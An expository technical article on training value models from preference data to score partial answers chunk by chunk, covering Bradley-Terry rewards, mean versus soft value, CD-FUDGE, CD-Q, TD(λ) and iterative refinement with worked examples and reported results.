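# Value models trained on preference data for scoring partial text chunk by chunk

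## Preference data, reward models and the value of an unfinished answer

A value model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an unfinished answer and predicts the quality of the finished answer. Its main use is to steer a large language model without changing it. The language model generates several possible continuations, the value model scores each one, and generation continues from the highest-scoring one. The method took its present form between 2021 and 2024. Yang and Klein's FUDGE (2021) attached a separate predictor to a frozen text generator. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, recast the idea as reinforcement learning, and Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance*, combined a trained value model with scores from a language model's own probabilities. More recently,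 *KARL* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter value model that estimates the chance of success from any point in an agent's work and uses those estimates to choose among candidate next steps.

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the prompt and the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token from that distribution, appends it, and repeats until it draws a special end-of-text marker. The base model is the frozen language model whose output someone wants to steer. A prefix is an unfinished answer, from its first token up to some point. A chunk is a run of consecutive tokens, often 5 to 50, that the steering procedure generates and judges as one unit. Adding a chunk to a prefix gives a longer prefix, so the only randomness comes from the model's draws, a fact that some of the mathematics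 below depends on.

### From comparisons to a reward

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to grade one on an absolute scale. Most training data for this purpose therefore consists of preference pairs, each with two complete answers to one prompt and a label marking the better one. One widely used dataset, TL;DR, pairs Reddit posts with two candidate summaries and a human choice between them. The labels can also be synthetic. For some experiments, Liu and colleagues treated an existing scoring network as the "gold" standard and sampled labels from the probabilities it implied.

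To turn comparisons into scores, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a hidden score r(x, y) and sets

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores mean a coin flip. A lead of 1 means a 73% chance of being preferred, a lead of 2 means 88%, and a lead of 3 means 95%. A reward model is a network that learns such scores from preference pairs. For each pair, with y_w the preferred answer and y_l the other, training minimizes the loss

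−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ).

If the network scores the preferred answer 2 points higher than the other answer, the loss is about 0.13; if it scores it 2 points lower, the loss is about 2.13. This is ordinary binary classification, with the score difference as the log-odds. The trained reward model's score for a finished answer is the final reward.

The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes nothing. The scale is fixed, because a difference of one unit always corresponds to the same odds that one answer is preferred over the other. The rewards that a value model learns to predict are also imperfect. The reward model that Mudgal and colleagues trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons agreed with the human label on 80% of its training pairs and 71% of the test pairs.

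The training loss for a reward model compares only complete answers. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model can therefore fit the comparisons perfectly and still assign any value to a prefix. In the extreme case, a model that outputs zero for every prefix and the correct score for every complete answer has a perfect training loss. If it is used to steer generation, every candidate token gets the same bonus until the very end, so the text comes out as if it were unguided. A real network will rarely output exact zeros, but training hasn't determined what its scores for prefixes mean. Scoring a prefix as if it were a complete answer can also mislead, because a summary that stops before the main point is a bad summary but may be an excellent start.

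### The value of a prefix

What a steering procedure needs at the halfway point is a forecast, and a forecast has to say who will do the rest of the writing. The value of a prefix is the expected final reward when a stated model finishes the answer:

V_π(x, prefix) = E[ r(x, finished answer) ], with π writing everything after the prefix.

Liu and colleagues give the definition in this general form, for any π. Mudgal and colleagues fix π as the base model and set the reward of every intermediate step to zero, so that the whole reward arrives with the end-of-text marker. The subscript matters because the value of a partial text depends on who or what finishes it. For example, an opening that sets up a short but difficult proof is worth a lot if a strong mathematician will finish it, but very little if a weak one will.

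Following the definition, one can estimate a prefix's value directly by having π finish it many times, scoring each result with the reward model, and averaging the scores. This is far too slow for every candidate at every step, so people train a value model, usually by regression on such scores, to predict the value in a single pass.

### How far to steer, and why leave the model frozen

Picking text for its reward alone is risky, because the reward model is wrong in places and a determined optimizer finds them. The usual remedy is to charge for drift. KL divergence measures the drift: it is the average, over answers y that the steered model π writes, of log( π(y|x) / base(y|x) ). The KL-regularized objective is then to find the π that maximizes

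E_π[ r(x, y) ] − (1/λ) · KL(π ‖ base).

At λ = 0 the KL penalty is infinite and the base model stays unchanged; as λ grows, reward counts for more. (Papers often write β or η for 1/λ, and a few write β for λ itself.) *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (September 2026) still treated this objective as canonical for alignment at generation time. Mudgal and colleagues limited their comparisons to KL values below 10, because above that steered models show clear signs of overfitting to the reward.

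The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = base(y|x) · exp(λ · r(x, y)) / Z(x).

π* multiplies each answer's base probability by an exponential bonus for its reward, and Z(x) rescales the results to sum to one. With λ = 1, the bonus for a reward of 3 is about 20 times the bonus for a reward of 0. Nobody can sample from π* directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. Fine-tuning approximates π* by changing the base model's weights, while steering is meant to approximate it without changing them.

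One argument for steering is that training requires fewer resources. In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) count the extra networks that each method must load and call during training. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, needs two besides the model it updates. DPO, which fine-tunes directly on preference pairs, needs one. Training a reward model needs none, and the reward model can be much smaller than the model it later guides. With PPO or DPO, new preference data also means fine-tuning the large model again.

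Flexibility probably matters as much as compute. Mudgal and colleagues trained a value model for one small PaLM 2 model and then used it, without retraining, to steer larger ones. It did about as well on these as their strongest baseline, best-of-N, which generates N complete answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. They also added a length penalty during generation, whereas fine-tuning would have required a new training run for each setting of the penalty. A value model can also be much smaller than the model it steers. In *Q♯*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a 1-billion-parameter value model to steer a frozen 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which raised its accuracy on competition mathematics from 60.6% to 63.1%. Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) point out in *PITA* that fine-tuning is sometimes impossible because a model's owner keeps its weights private.

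Steering a model with a reward during generation avoids fine-tuning it, but makes every answer slower to produce. In the summarization test of Rashid and colleagues, earlier reward-guided methods took an average of 19.4 seconds per generation, while their own method, which scores all possible next tokens in one pass, took 2.99 seconds. Steering suits people who often change their reward or base model, or who cannot train the model at all. A company that serves one fixed behaviour to millions of users will usually do better to fine-tune once.

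### Mean value and soft value

Steering by the value defined above, in which the base model finishes the answer, does not lead to π*. This is the mean value, which most value models learn.

The quantity that does lead there comes out of a short calculation. Take the formula for π* and add up the probabilities of all complete answers that begin with a given prefix. The total is proportional to

base(prefix) · E_base[ exp(λ · r) | prefix ],

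where the expectation runs over the base model's own ways of finishing. The soft value is the logarithm of that expectation, put back on the scale of the reward:

V_soft(prefix) = (1/λ) · log E_base[ exp(λ · r) | prefix ].

Dividing the total for a longer prefix by the total for the shorter one gives the next-step rule. To sample from π*, take each candidate's base probability, multiply it by exp(λ · V_soft) of the prefix it would produce, and rescale. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, state the rule for single tokens and for chunks alike, and it is exact at every step. (An implicit value score, the log-probability difference between a tuned and an untuned language model, estimates λ times this same soft value, up to a constant for the prompt.)

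Mudgal and colleagues' rule has the same form but uses the mean value in place of the soft one. It is the correct solution to a different problem, in which each token's expected improvement in mean value is weighed against the KL penalty for that token alone. This treats the rest of the answer as though the base model would write it unaided, even though the later tokens will be steered too. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge in a remark that this objective is more restrictive than the whole-answer one.

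A small example shows what this can do. Suppose a search must choose between two prefixes. When the base model finishes prefix A, the final reward is always 1. When it finishes prefix B, the final reward is 3 in 30% of cases and 0 in the other 70%. The mean values are 1 for A and 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 for B, so A wins. At λ = 1 the soft value of A is still 1, because there is nothing to average. For B it is

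log( 0.3 · e³ + 0.7 · e⁰ ) = log( 6.03 + 0.70 ) = log 6.73 ≈ 1.91,

and B wins easily. How strongly the soft value favours B depends on λ:

| λ | Soft value of A | Soft value of B |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 (the mean) | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.43 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.91 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.40 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.76 |
| no limit (the maximum) | 1 | 3 |

The ranking flips at λ ≈ 0.10, which is very mild steering. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which the soft value ranges from the mean reward to the best achievable reward.

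The 1.91 is also the expected reward after B under optimal steering, minus the KL penalty for that steering. Suppose a single later choice decides whether B ends with a reward of 3 or 0, and the base model takes the good branch 30% of the time. The optimal steered model raises this to about 90%, which brings the expected reward to 2.69 and incurs a KL penalty of 0.78, leaving 1.91. The soft value of a prefix therefore accounts for optimal steering after it, yet the formula needs only the base model's completions.

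If the base model starts A and B equally often, the exact rule at λ = 1 picks B 71% of the time and gets an average final reward of 2.20. The same rule with mean values picks B 47% of the time and averages 1.80. The exact rule diverges more from the base model, but it still scores higher after subtracting the KL penalty, 1.55 to 1.43.

Zhou and colleagues use a similar two-branch example to argue against Controlled Decoding. One branch always gives a reward of 0.1, and the other gives 1 in 5% of cases and 0 otherwise. As the KL penalty shrinks toward zero, steering by mean value converges on the first branch, while the optimal policy takes the second and obtains the reward of 1.

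The two definitions would not disagree at either fork if rewards took only two values, such as right and wrong. With reward 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean value is the probability p of success, and the soft value is (1/λ) · log(1 + p(e^λ − 1)), which rises whenever p rises. Both definitions therefore rank any set of prefixes in the same order, and a search that keeps only the top candidate makes the same choice under either. This applies to KARL's value model, which predicts success.

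The definitions still differ in how strongly they favor better prefixes when the procedure samples instead of taking the top candidate. At λ = 10, the setting in most of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the exact rule gives a prefix that is certain to succeed twice the weight of one with a 50% chance, while the mean-value rule gives it 148 times the weight. For prefixes that are very unlikely to succeed, the mean-value rule favors the better one too little. Raising the chance of success from 0.1% to 1% multiplies the weight by almost ten under the exact rule but increases it by only 9% under the mean-value rule.

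Measurements on mathematics problems fit this arithmetic. With Llama 3 8B on grade-school problems, Zhou and colleagues report 69.1% accuracy for the base model, 77.8% with mean-value guidance and 78.4% with soft-value guidance. The KL divergence was 6.39 with mean-value guidance and 2.65 with soft-value guidance. With Llama 3.1 8B on competition problems, the accuracies were 43.9%, 45.3% and 46.7%, and the KL divergences were 26.8 and 8.69, in the same order. The accuracy gaps are weak evidence about the choice of target because Q♯ also collects fresh training data from the steered model, and in a separate test a second round of such data added about one point by itself. The KL gap is much larger and is what one would expect if mean-value guidance overreacts to differences between good prefixes.

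The value a method learns can also differ from the one it defines. Bobbili and colleagues avoid a reward model by rewriting the soft value in terms of preference probabilities. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that one answer beats a fixed reference answer equal the difference in their rewards, so those log-odds can replace the reward inside the exponential without approximation. In the implementation, however, the network learns the average probability of beating the reference, and the log-odds are computed from that average. For the two prefixes, with a reference answer of reward 1, the average probability for B is about 45%. This gives B a score of 0.81 against A's 1, so B's advantage, which the soft value was meant to detect, is lost.

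### Which value suits a search

Most procedures that work with chunks generate a few candidates, keep the best and continue from there, rather than sampling from π*. For such a search, the right forecast is the expected final reward given how the search itself will continue. In the example, suppose the next chunk settles whether B ends with 3 or with 0, and the search will draw K candidates for that chunk and keep the best. The expected reward after B is then 3 × (1 − 0.7^K), which is 0.90 for K = 1, 1.53 for K = 2, 1.97 for K = 3 and 2.28 for K = 4. The mean value is right only for K = 1, where there is no selection. With two or more candidates, B is the better choice, and the soft value at λ = 1 falls between the figures for two and three. This assumes that the later scores distinguish the good branch from the bad one. If they do not, selection adds nothing and the mean value is the right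 forecast for any K.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) make the general version of this argument in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*. They define the ideal value as the expected reward when the optimal steered model finishes the answer. This definition leaves out the KL penalty, so in the example it gives B 2.69 instead of 1.91, and using it in the sampling rule would favor B somewhat too strongly. They attribute much of the weakness of earlier methods to training only on base-model completions. They instead steer with the current value model, score the resulting answers, and retrain on them, which brings the forecast closer to what the search will do.

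The soft value could in principle avoid the extra rounds, because it is an expectation over base-model completions. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) estimates it for whole prompts by sampling several answers from the base model and averaging. But rare, high-reward completions dominate an average of exponentials, so the estimate is poor when the sample misses them. Even for B, where the good ending is not rare, four sampled completions will miss it 24% of the time and give an estimated value of 0.

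Rashid and colleagues argue for scoring a prefix by the maximum, the reward of its best possible completion. In their example, one prefix leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability and another always leads to 4. The means are 0 and 4, so steering by the mean favors the second prefix and misses the best answer available. They also argue that a score meant to improve the base model should not depend on what that model tends to write. *MaxCode* (2026), which searches for faster code, also trains toward a maximum, the larger of the best reward so far (with a discount) and the best still reachable.

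The argument is strong for pure search. Rohatgi and colleagues show that beam search, which keeps several prefixes alive at each round, finds the best answer even with a single prefix if its scores are exact maximum values, but can fail badly with exact mean values. In their construction, at a length of 20 binary digits, the base model writes every string equally often. Strings that start with 0 and end in ten zeros earn 1, strings that start with 1 earn 1/512, and all others earn nothing. The mean value is 1/1024 after an opening 0 and 1/512 after an opening 1, so beam search discards every prefix that could earn 1 unless it keeps more than 512 prefixes alive. Sampling strings in proportion to their reward does far better, with an average reward of about 1/3.

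The soft value can fail in the same way. If the reward for strings that start with 1 is raised to one half and λ is about 12.5, the soft values are 0.44 after a 0 and 0.50 after a 1. Beam search then ends with a reward of one half, while sampling from π* averages about two thirds. The soft value is still the right weight for sampling, but beam search uses it as a ranking. In this example, a λ above 13.9 would correct the ranking.

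The maximum ignores how hard the best completion is to find. A prefix with one chance in ten thousand of reaching reward 3 has a maximum value of 3, the same as a prefix that reaches it every time, but its soft value at λ = 1 is 0.002. Exact maximum values would also hardly separate one prefix from another, because almost any opening can in principle lead to an excellent answer, if only by starting over. The maximum isn't needed to favor the risky prefix in the example with 6 and −6, since that prefix's soft value at λ = 1 is 5.3, already above 4. A real search selects among perhaps four or sixteen candidates per step, and for such a search a soft value with λ matched roughly to how strongly the search selects looks like the best of the three definitions. The mean is a reasonable substitute when rewards are binary or when the candidates have a similar spread of outcomes.

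*From Correctness to Utility* (Zhou, Cao and Ye, June 2026) scores a prefix of a mathematical solution by its gain, which is the rate at which a model solves the problem with the prefix minus the rate at which the same model solves it from scratch. The paper distinguishes gain from value, which is the likelihood of success given the prefix. For one problem and one solver, though, gain is the mean value minus a constant, so both rank the prefixes in the same order. The subtraction would matter when comparing prefixes of different problems, but every training pair compares two prefixes of the same problem. The from-scratch rate therefore cancels out of the difference and remains only in a scale factor for each solver.

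Zhou and colleagues' new step is to have six small models from different developers finish the answer, instead of the base model. Each model completes a prefix eight times, and the six rescaled results are averaged, so the target is the prefix's mean value under a panel of solvers. In beam search, a scorer trained on this target beat a value-style scorer trained on the same pool of prefixes, for example by 73.6% to 53.0% on 500 competition problems with Llama 3.1 8B and the largest search budget. Since the subtraction cancels, the gain must come from the panel, the pairwise training or the filtering of unreliable pairs. Another test suggests that the panel accounts for at least part of it. A version that gave the weaker solvers more weight worked better for steering the 8-billion-parameter Llama, while a version that favoured the stronger solvers worked better for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen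 model.

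## Training a value model by regression on reward scores

Most value models come out of a two-stage process, in which a reward model supplies the training targets for a second network. Step by step:

1. Fit a reward model to the preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.
2. Collect complete answers to many prompts, usually by sampling them from the base model.
3. Score each complete answer once with the reward model.
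4. Cut each answer after every token, and give every resulting prefix the final reward of the whole answer as its target.
5. Train the value model to predict that target from the prompt and the prefix.

An answer of 200 tokens with a final reward of 1.4 becomes 200 training examples, all with the target 1.4. Only step 1 uses the preference labels, so the prompts in step 2 need no labels and can come from anywhere. Mudgal and colleagues trained their reward model on Anthropic's comparisons but trained the value models on prompts from a large corpus of Reddit conversations. This makes training data easy to get, but the reward model has to score text unlike the text it was trained on.

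Integrated Value Guidance uses the same method. In their experiments on film reviews and summaries, Liu and colleagues first train a reward model on the preference pairs, then train the value model on that reward model's scores. The value model is never trained on which answer won, although the paper introduces it as "a directly trained prefix scorer" fitted to the preference dataset. (A network can be trained on pairs of truncated answers without a reward model, but that is a different method.) Because the labels in these experiments were synthetic, three approximations separate the "gold" scores from the value model: labels drawn at random from the gold scores, a reward model fitted to the labels, and a value model fitted to the reward model.

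### The loss and what minimizes it

For an answer y to a prompt x, with y≤t standing for its first t tokens, the training loss is

ℓ(x, y) = ½ · Σₜ ( V(x, y≤t) − r(x, y) )².

Mudgal and colleagues call a value model trained this way CD-FUDGE, after the 2021 method it adapts.

If n answers in the training data begin with the same prefix and have final rewards r₁ to rₙ, and the value model outputs v for that prefix, these predictions contribute ½ · Σ(v − rᵢ)² to the loss. The derivative with respect to v is Σ(v − rᵢ), which is zero when v is the average of the rewards. The best prediction for a prefix is therefore the average final reward of the training answers that share it. For example, if the rewards are 3, 0 and 0, the best prediction is 1.

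Past the first few words, almost every prefix occurs in only one training answer, so the average reward for that prefix is that answer's reward. A network flexible enough to store each prefix separately would memorize these rewards and be unable to predict rewards for new prefixes. The method works because similar prefixes share the same weights, which makes the network average over them. The risk of memorization is one reason to train briefly. Mudgal and colleagues stopped after half an epoch (half a pass through the data) when the reward was answer length, and after one epoch when it was helpfulness and harmlessness.

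They also prove that the reward from a single completion is, in principle, good enough as a training target. The gradient of the loss at one prefix is (V − r) times the gradient of V, where V is the predicted value and r is the reward. The average of r over the base model's possible completions is the true value, so the expected gradient is the same as with exact targets. The noise slows learning but doesn't bias it. Their proof that training converges also assumes that the loss satisfies a condition under which every stationary point is a global minimum, and this condition can't be guaranteed for a large network.

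The noise also makes it hard to tell from the training loss alone how good the model is. In the earlier example, where a prefix leads to a reward of 3 in 30% of cases and 0 otherwise, a perfect value model outputs 0.9, but its average squared error against individual rewards is 1.89. The loss therefore stays high even when the predictions are right.

The Bradley-Terry model also complicates regression because it allows an arbitrary constant to be added to all the rewards for a prompt. The value model has to predict this constant, although it doesn't affect the choice between two continuations of the same prompt. The model can lower its squared error considerably just by learning which prompts tend to get high scores, but this doesn't help with steering. Subtracting each prompt's average reward from the targets would remove the constant, provided there are several answers per prompt to average.

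The original method used labels where the later version uses rewards. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, wanted text with some attribute, such as a formal tone or a line of iambic pentameter. They trained a yes-or-no classifier on prefixes, with the label of the finished text as the target for each one. With the usual classification loss the best output is again an average, the fraction of texts with this beginning that end up having the attribute. By Bayes' rule,

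P(next token | prefix, attribute) ∝ P(attribute | prefix + token) · base(token | prefix),

so multiplying the classifier's probability by the base model's gives exact samples of base-model text with the attribute. In the terms used earlier, the classifier learns a soft value, for a reward of 0 when the attribute is present and minus infinity when it is absent. The squared-error version learns the mean value instead.

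### Whose value the model learns

The regression averages over the answers in the data, so it learns the value of a prefix when whoever wrote those answers finishes it. The base model does not appear in the loss, but if it wrote the answers, the regression learns its mean value. Mudgal and colleagues accordingly trained CD-FUDGE on samples from the base model to get the best performance.

The answers in a preference dataset usually come from several writers, so the value model learns an average of their rewards, weighted by how likely each writer is to have produced the given prefix. Suppose a strong and a weak model each wrote half of a dataset, with average rewards of 2 and 0. The strong model uses a certain opening in 30% of its answers and the weak model in 10%. Three quarters of the answers with this opening are then by the strong model, and the regression gives the opening a value of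 1.5. If the base model is about as good as the weak one, its own completions of the opening would average about 0. The value model overrates the opening because it has learned that the stronger model uses it more often. Such datasets also rarely contain more than one completion of any prefix, because two answers to the same prompt tend to diverge within a few words.

Integrated Value Guidance trained its value models on data of this kind. For film reviews, the answers came from a small GPT-2 model already tuned on reviews, while the models being steered were larger GPT-2 models without that tuning. For summaries, Liu and colleagues reused the answer pairs of an existing dataset and changed only the labels. For chat, they used UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with AI-generated ratings. Despite the mismatch, chunk-level beam search with the resulting value models raised the win rates of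 all four chat models they tried.

Other evidence also suggests that which model finishes the answer matters less than the definition implies. In *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, Liu and colleagues trained a value model on answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and used it with Llama models of three sizes. The average reward rose by 11.5 for the 1-billion model, 11.8 for the 3-billion model and 12.8 for the 8-billion model. This is probably because much of a prefix's value depends on what it already contains. For example, a false statement in the second sentence makes the answer worse regardless of which model writes the rest. However, all three models came from the same family, and the result might differ on tasks where skill in finishing matters more, such as long proofs.

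The same paper tested resistance to jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's safety training) using value models trained on answers from either the standard Llama 3 8B chat model or an uncensored version of it. The uncensored model gave safe answers 65.3% of the time without a value model, 81.0% with the one trained on the standard model's answers, and 86.2% with the one trained on its own answers. The standard model's rate rose from 92.9% to 96.1% with the value model trained on its own answers and to 97.5% with the one trained on the uncensored model's answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that the uncensored model's answers were more varied and so made better training data. But the uncensored model may have done better with that value model because it was trained on the model's own answers. Only the standard model's result favors variety over this explanation, and the difference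 there is about three answers out of 200 test prompts. The idea is still plausible, because a model that nearly always refuses supplies few examples of the failures that a value model should learn to detect.

### Several completions for each prefix

The direct cure for noisy targets is to replace each one with an average over several completions, known as a Monte Carlo estimate,

V̂(x, prefix) = (1/K) · Σₖ r(x, prefix + k-th completion),

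and training minimizes the squared distance to V̂ instead of to a single reward. Averaging K completions divides the variance of the target by K. For the prefix that ends at 3 or 0, the standard deviation falls from 1.37 with one completion to 0.43 with ten.

Completing a 200-token answer ten times from each of its prefixes requires generating about 199,000 new tokens, compared with 200 for the original answer. A chunk-level search needs values only at the ends of chunks, and completing only from the ends of 20-token chunks reduces the total to 9,000 tokens. That is still enough to generate 45 new answers of the same length to other prompts. For training a general value model, the new answers are probably more useful, since each adds new text as well as a new reward. Repeated completions make more sense when the outcome depends mostly on chance, as in the mathematics problems of Zhou, Cao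 and Ye, where an answer is either right or wrong.

Repeated completions are also the natural way to check a value model trained with less compute. *TPPO* (2026), on reinforcement learning for reasoning, estimates values at fixed points along a response by sampling continuations from each point. Their average reward estimates the same quantity that the critic (the value network inside PPO) is trained to predict. Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, checked their value models on half-finished answers, using ten completions for each. Such averages are noisy, so even a perfect value model would show a mean squared error of 0.19 against ten-completion averages for the 3-or-0 prefix.

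### Learning from later predictions

A value model can also supply its own targets. The mean value obeys a simple identity, known as the Bellman equation: the value of a prefix is the average of the values one token later, weighted by how likely the base model is to write each token. CD-Q, the training method that Mudgal and colleagues introduced, turns this identity into a loss,

ℓ(x, y) = ½ · Σₜ ( V(x, y≤t) − vₜ )²,

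where vₜ = r(x, y) if the answer ends at t, and otherwise

vₜ = Σ_z base(z | x, y≤t) · V(x, y≤t + z), with z running over the whole vocabulary.

Training treats vₜ as a fixed number and adjusts only V(x, y≤t) toward it. Suppose that after "The film was" the base model gives "great" a probability of 0.6, "dull" 0.3 and "long" 0.1, and that the current value model scores the three longer prefixes at 2, −1 and 0. The target for "The film was" is 1.2 − 0.3 + 0 = 0.9, whichever word came next in the training answer. Using current predictions as targets is called bootstrapping. At the start of training, only the targets at the ends of answers are meaningful, and their information spreads back to earlier prefixes as training continues.

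The weights in the sum are the base model's probabilities, so the target is still the base model's value even if the answers come from another source. This removes the problem of mixed authorship in preference data. But training needs the base model's probabilities at every position, and it relies on the value model's estimates for tokens that nobody wrote. If no answer in the data continues with "dull", no reward ever corrects the −1. Mudgal and colleagues report that a modified version of the procedure provably converges, which is a weaker assurance than they have for CD-FUDGE.

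Summing over the vocabulary is also awkward in practice. A separate pass for each of tens of thousands of tokens would be far too slow, so the network needs an output for every token. Han and colleagues tried this with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with 32,000 outputs and had trouble with rare tokens, whose weights get so few updates that their scores are close to arbitrary. Training with the exact sum did much worse than training with only the token that actually came next. Han and colleagues suspect that the sum adds the rare tokens' bad scores to the training targets. A rare token has little weight in the sum, so its score would have to be far off to matter, but their other results are consistent with this explanation. Restricting steering to the most likely tokens helped a great deal, and results began to degrade only when more than about 2,000 tokens were allowed. They did better with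 a network that adds a correction for each token, initially zero, to a shared value, so that rare tokens keep the shared value. The best of these designs still did worse than a plain value model with one output.

For a value model with one output, the simplest bootstrapped target is the value of the next prefix in the training answer. *The LLM Already Knows* (2025), which estimates how difficult a question is for a given language model, trains its value function this way. It minimizes the squared difference between the prediction at one token and the slightly discounted prediction at the next, with the actual reward as the target at the end. This needs no sum and no base-model probabilities. But the next token comes from whoever wrote the training answer, so the method learns the value of a prefix when that writer continues it, as CD-FUDGE does.

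Han and colleagues used a blend of the two kinds of target called TD(λ), where TD stands for temporal difference. Its λ has nothing to do with the strength of steering, so κ replaces it here. For a prefix with n tokens still to come, the target is

(1 − κ) · [ V₁ + κ·V₂ + κ²·V₃ + … + κⁿ⁻²·Vₙ₋₁ ] + κⁿ⁻¹ · r,

where Vᵢ is the current prediction i tokens further on. At κ = 1 only the final reward is left, which is the CD-FUDGE target. At κ = 0 only the next prediction is left. Han and colleagues mostly used 0.95, which is closer to bootstrapping than it looks. Twenty tokens before the end, the actual reward makes up 38% of the target; a hundred tokens before the end, it makes up 0.6%.

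In theory, the final reward is an unbiased training target but varies a lot from one answer to the next, while a later prediction varies less but is biased for as long as the value model is wrong. The measured differences are mostly small. Han and colleagues found a slight loss from κ = 0 on summaries, and in dialogue their method achieved more reward for a given KL divergence than regression on final rewards. Liu and colleagues reran both methods with beam search for *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*. On summaries, the average reward was 4.15 for TD(λ) and 4.05 for plain regression, and in dialogue it was about 2.7 for each.

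The largest reported difference between CD-Q and CD-FUDGE comes from a test in which Mudgal and colleagues used answer length as the reward, to avoid any error from a reward model. Blockwise best-of-K with CD-Q did as well as best-of-N with far fewer samples, while the CD-FUDGE version did much worse. CD-FUDGE was also much noisier at predicting the lengths of answers in the test set, which they suspect is why it did badly.

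The explanation is reasonable, but the test was indirect because it used finished answers. Both methods train on the exact reward at the end of an answer, where no text remains to be predicted, so the extra noise must have come from elsewhere, most likely from the noisy targets for earlier prefixes, which shape the same weights. The finding also may not carry over to learned rewards. On helpfulness and harmlessness, both value models substantially improved blockwise search and identified the human-preferred answer about equally often.

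### Retraining on steered answers

None of these targets reflects the steering that a search applies to the rest of the answer. The iterative refinement method that Liu and colleagues published at the ACL conference in July 2026 deals with this by changing the data and keeping the squared-error loss. Each round goes as follows:

1. Sample four complete answers to every prompt, from the base model in the first round and from the steered model afterwards.
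2. Score them with the reward model.
3. Train the value model on all their prefixes, with the final rewards as targets.
4. Use the new value model to steer the base model in the next round.

The four answers to a prompt rarely share more than a few opening words, so nearly every prefix still has a single reward as its target. Sampling from the steered model is slow, so the method applies the value model only at every second or fourth token. Applying it at every fourth token made sampling 2.7 to 4.4 times faster, with little or no loss in reward.

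Liu and colleagues compared the results in blockwise beam search, using a 1-billion-parameter value model on a 3-billion-parameter base model for summaries and an 8-billion-parameter one for dialogue. The average rewards were:

| Training method | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on final rewards (FUDGE) | 4.05 | about 2.7 |
| TD(λ), as in Value Augmented Sampling | 4.15 | about 2.7 |
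| One round, four answers per prompt | 4.25 | 2.8 |
| Two rounds, four answers per prompt | 4.3 | 3.1 |

A third round in dialogue raised the reward only to 3.15. The reward model that scored these outputs had also supplied the training targets, so part of any gain could come from exploiting its mistakes. As a check, GPT-4 compared dialogue answers from each method with those of the unsteered model. It preferred the steered answers 77.5% of the time after iterative refinement, 68.5% with TD(λ) and 64.9% with plain regression. It preferred answers from a model fine-tuned with DPO 72.5% of the time.

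The comparison is not quite fair to the older methods. By the paper's estimate, iterative refinement takes eight times the training compute of plain regression, which is what four answers per prompt and two rounds would require. Some of the advantage must be due to more data, but probably not all of it, because in a single round a fifth base-model answer per prompt added little to what four had achieved. Much of the increase from 2.8 to 3.1 in dialogue is therefore probably due to where the new answers came from. On summaries, the second round added almost nothing.

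Even after two rounds, the value model predicts the outcome when a mildly steered model samples the rest of the answer, whereas beam search keeps the best of several candidates at each step. Base-model probabilities also still limit what the search can find. Liu and colleagues note that their method cannot discover good answers entirely outside what the base model typically writes.

### Architecture, data and cost

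A typical value model is a pretrained language model with its output layer replaced by a linear layer that produces one number. Its output at each token depends only on the text up to that token, so one pass over a complete answer gives predictions for all its prefixes. Training on 200 prefixes of an answer therefore takes no more compute than training on the complete answer alone.

| Method | Value model | Source of training answers | Target for a prefix |
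|---|---|---|---|
| FUDGE, Yang and Klein | Small recurrent networks | GPT-2 Medium | Label of the finished text |
| CD-FUDGE, Mudgal and colleagues | PaLM 2-XXS | Base model | Final reward |
| CD-Q, Mudgal and colleagues | PaLM 2-XXS | Any | Weighted average of next-token values |
| Value Augmented Sampling, Han and colleagues | Llama 7B or Pythia 1B | Base model | TD(λ) blend |
| Integrated Value Guidance, Liu and colleagues | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) for reviews and summaries | Preference dataset | Final reward |
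| Iterative refinement, Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | Base model, then steered model | Final reward |

Much smaller networks can work if they take another model's internal activations as input. For one language task, Rohatgi and colleagues trained a single layer of eight neurons, about 7,200 parameters, on top of a half-billion-parameter Qwen model. They were comparing sampling algorithms and did not try to build the best value model. Such small networks fail when the activations do not contain the relevant information in an accessible form. Yang and Klein suspected this was why predictors attached to GPT-2's last hidden layer did very poorly on metre and rhyme, while their own small networks, which took the text directly as input, did well.

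Larger value models steer better but take more resources to train. When Han and colleagues replaced a 7-billion-parameter value model with a 1-billion-parameter one, performance in dialogue dropped, but GPT-4 still rated the steered answers above the unsteered ones 68% of the time. To reduce the resources needed to train the 7-billion-parameter version, they froze the pretrained weights and trained only small added matrices (a technique called LoRA) and the final linear layer.

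The amount of data varies enormously. Yang and Klein sampled 10 million texts for their poetry task, in which almost no sample met all the requirements. Han and colleagues needed only 8,000 queries with GPT-3.5's responses to train a value model for the use of a home-search tool, where the reward was success or failure. With one worked example in the prompt, steering raised GPT-3.5's success rate from 62.8% to 84.5%. In a separate test they varied the size of the training set and measured both the error against ten-completion averages and the reward after steering:

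| Training examples | Mean squared error | Reward of steered answers |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.852 | 0.287 |
| 64,000 | 0.811 | 0.355 |
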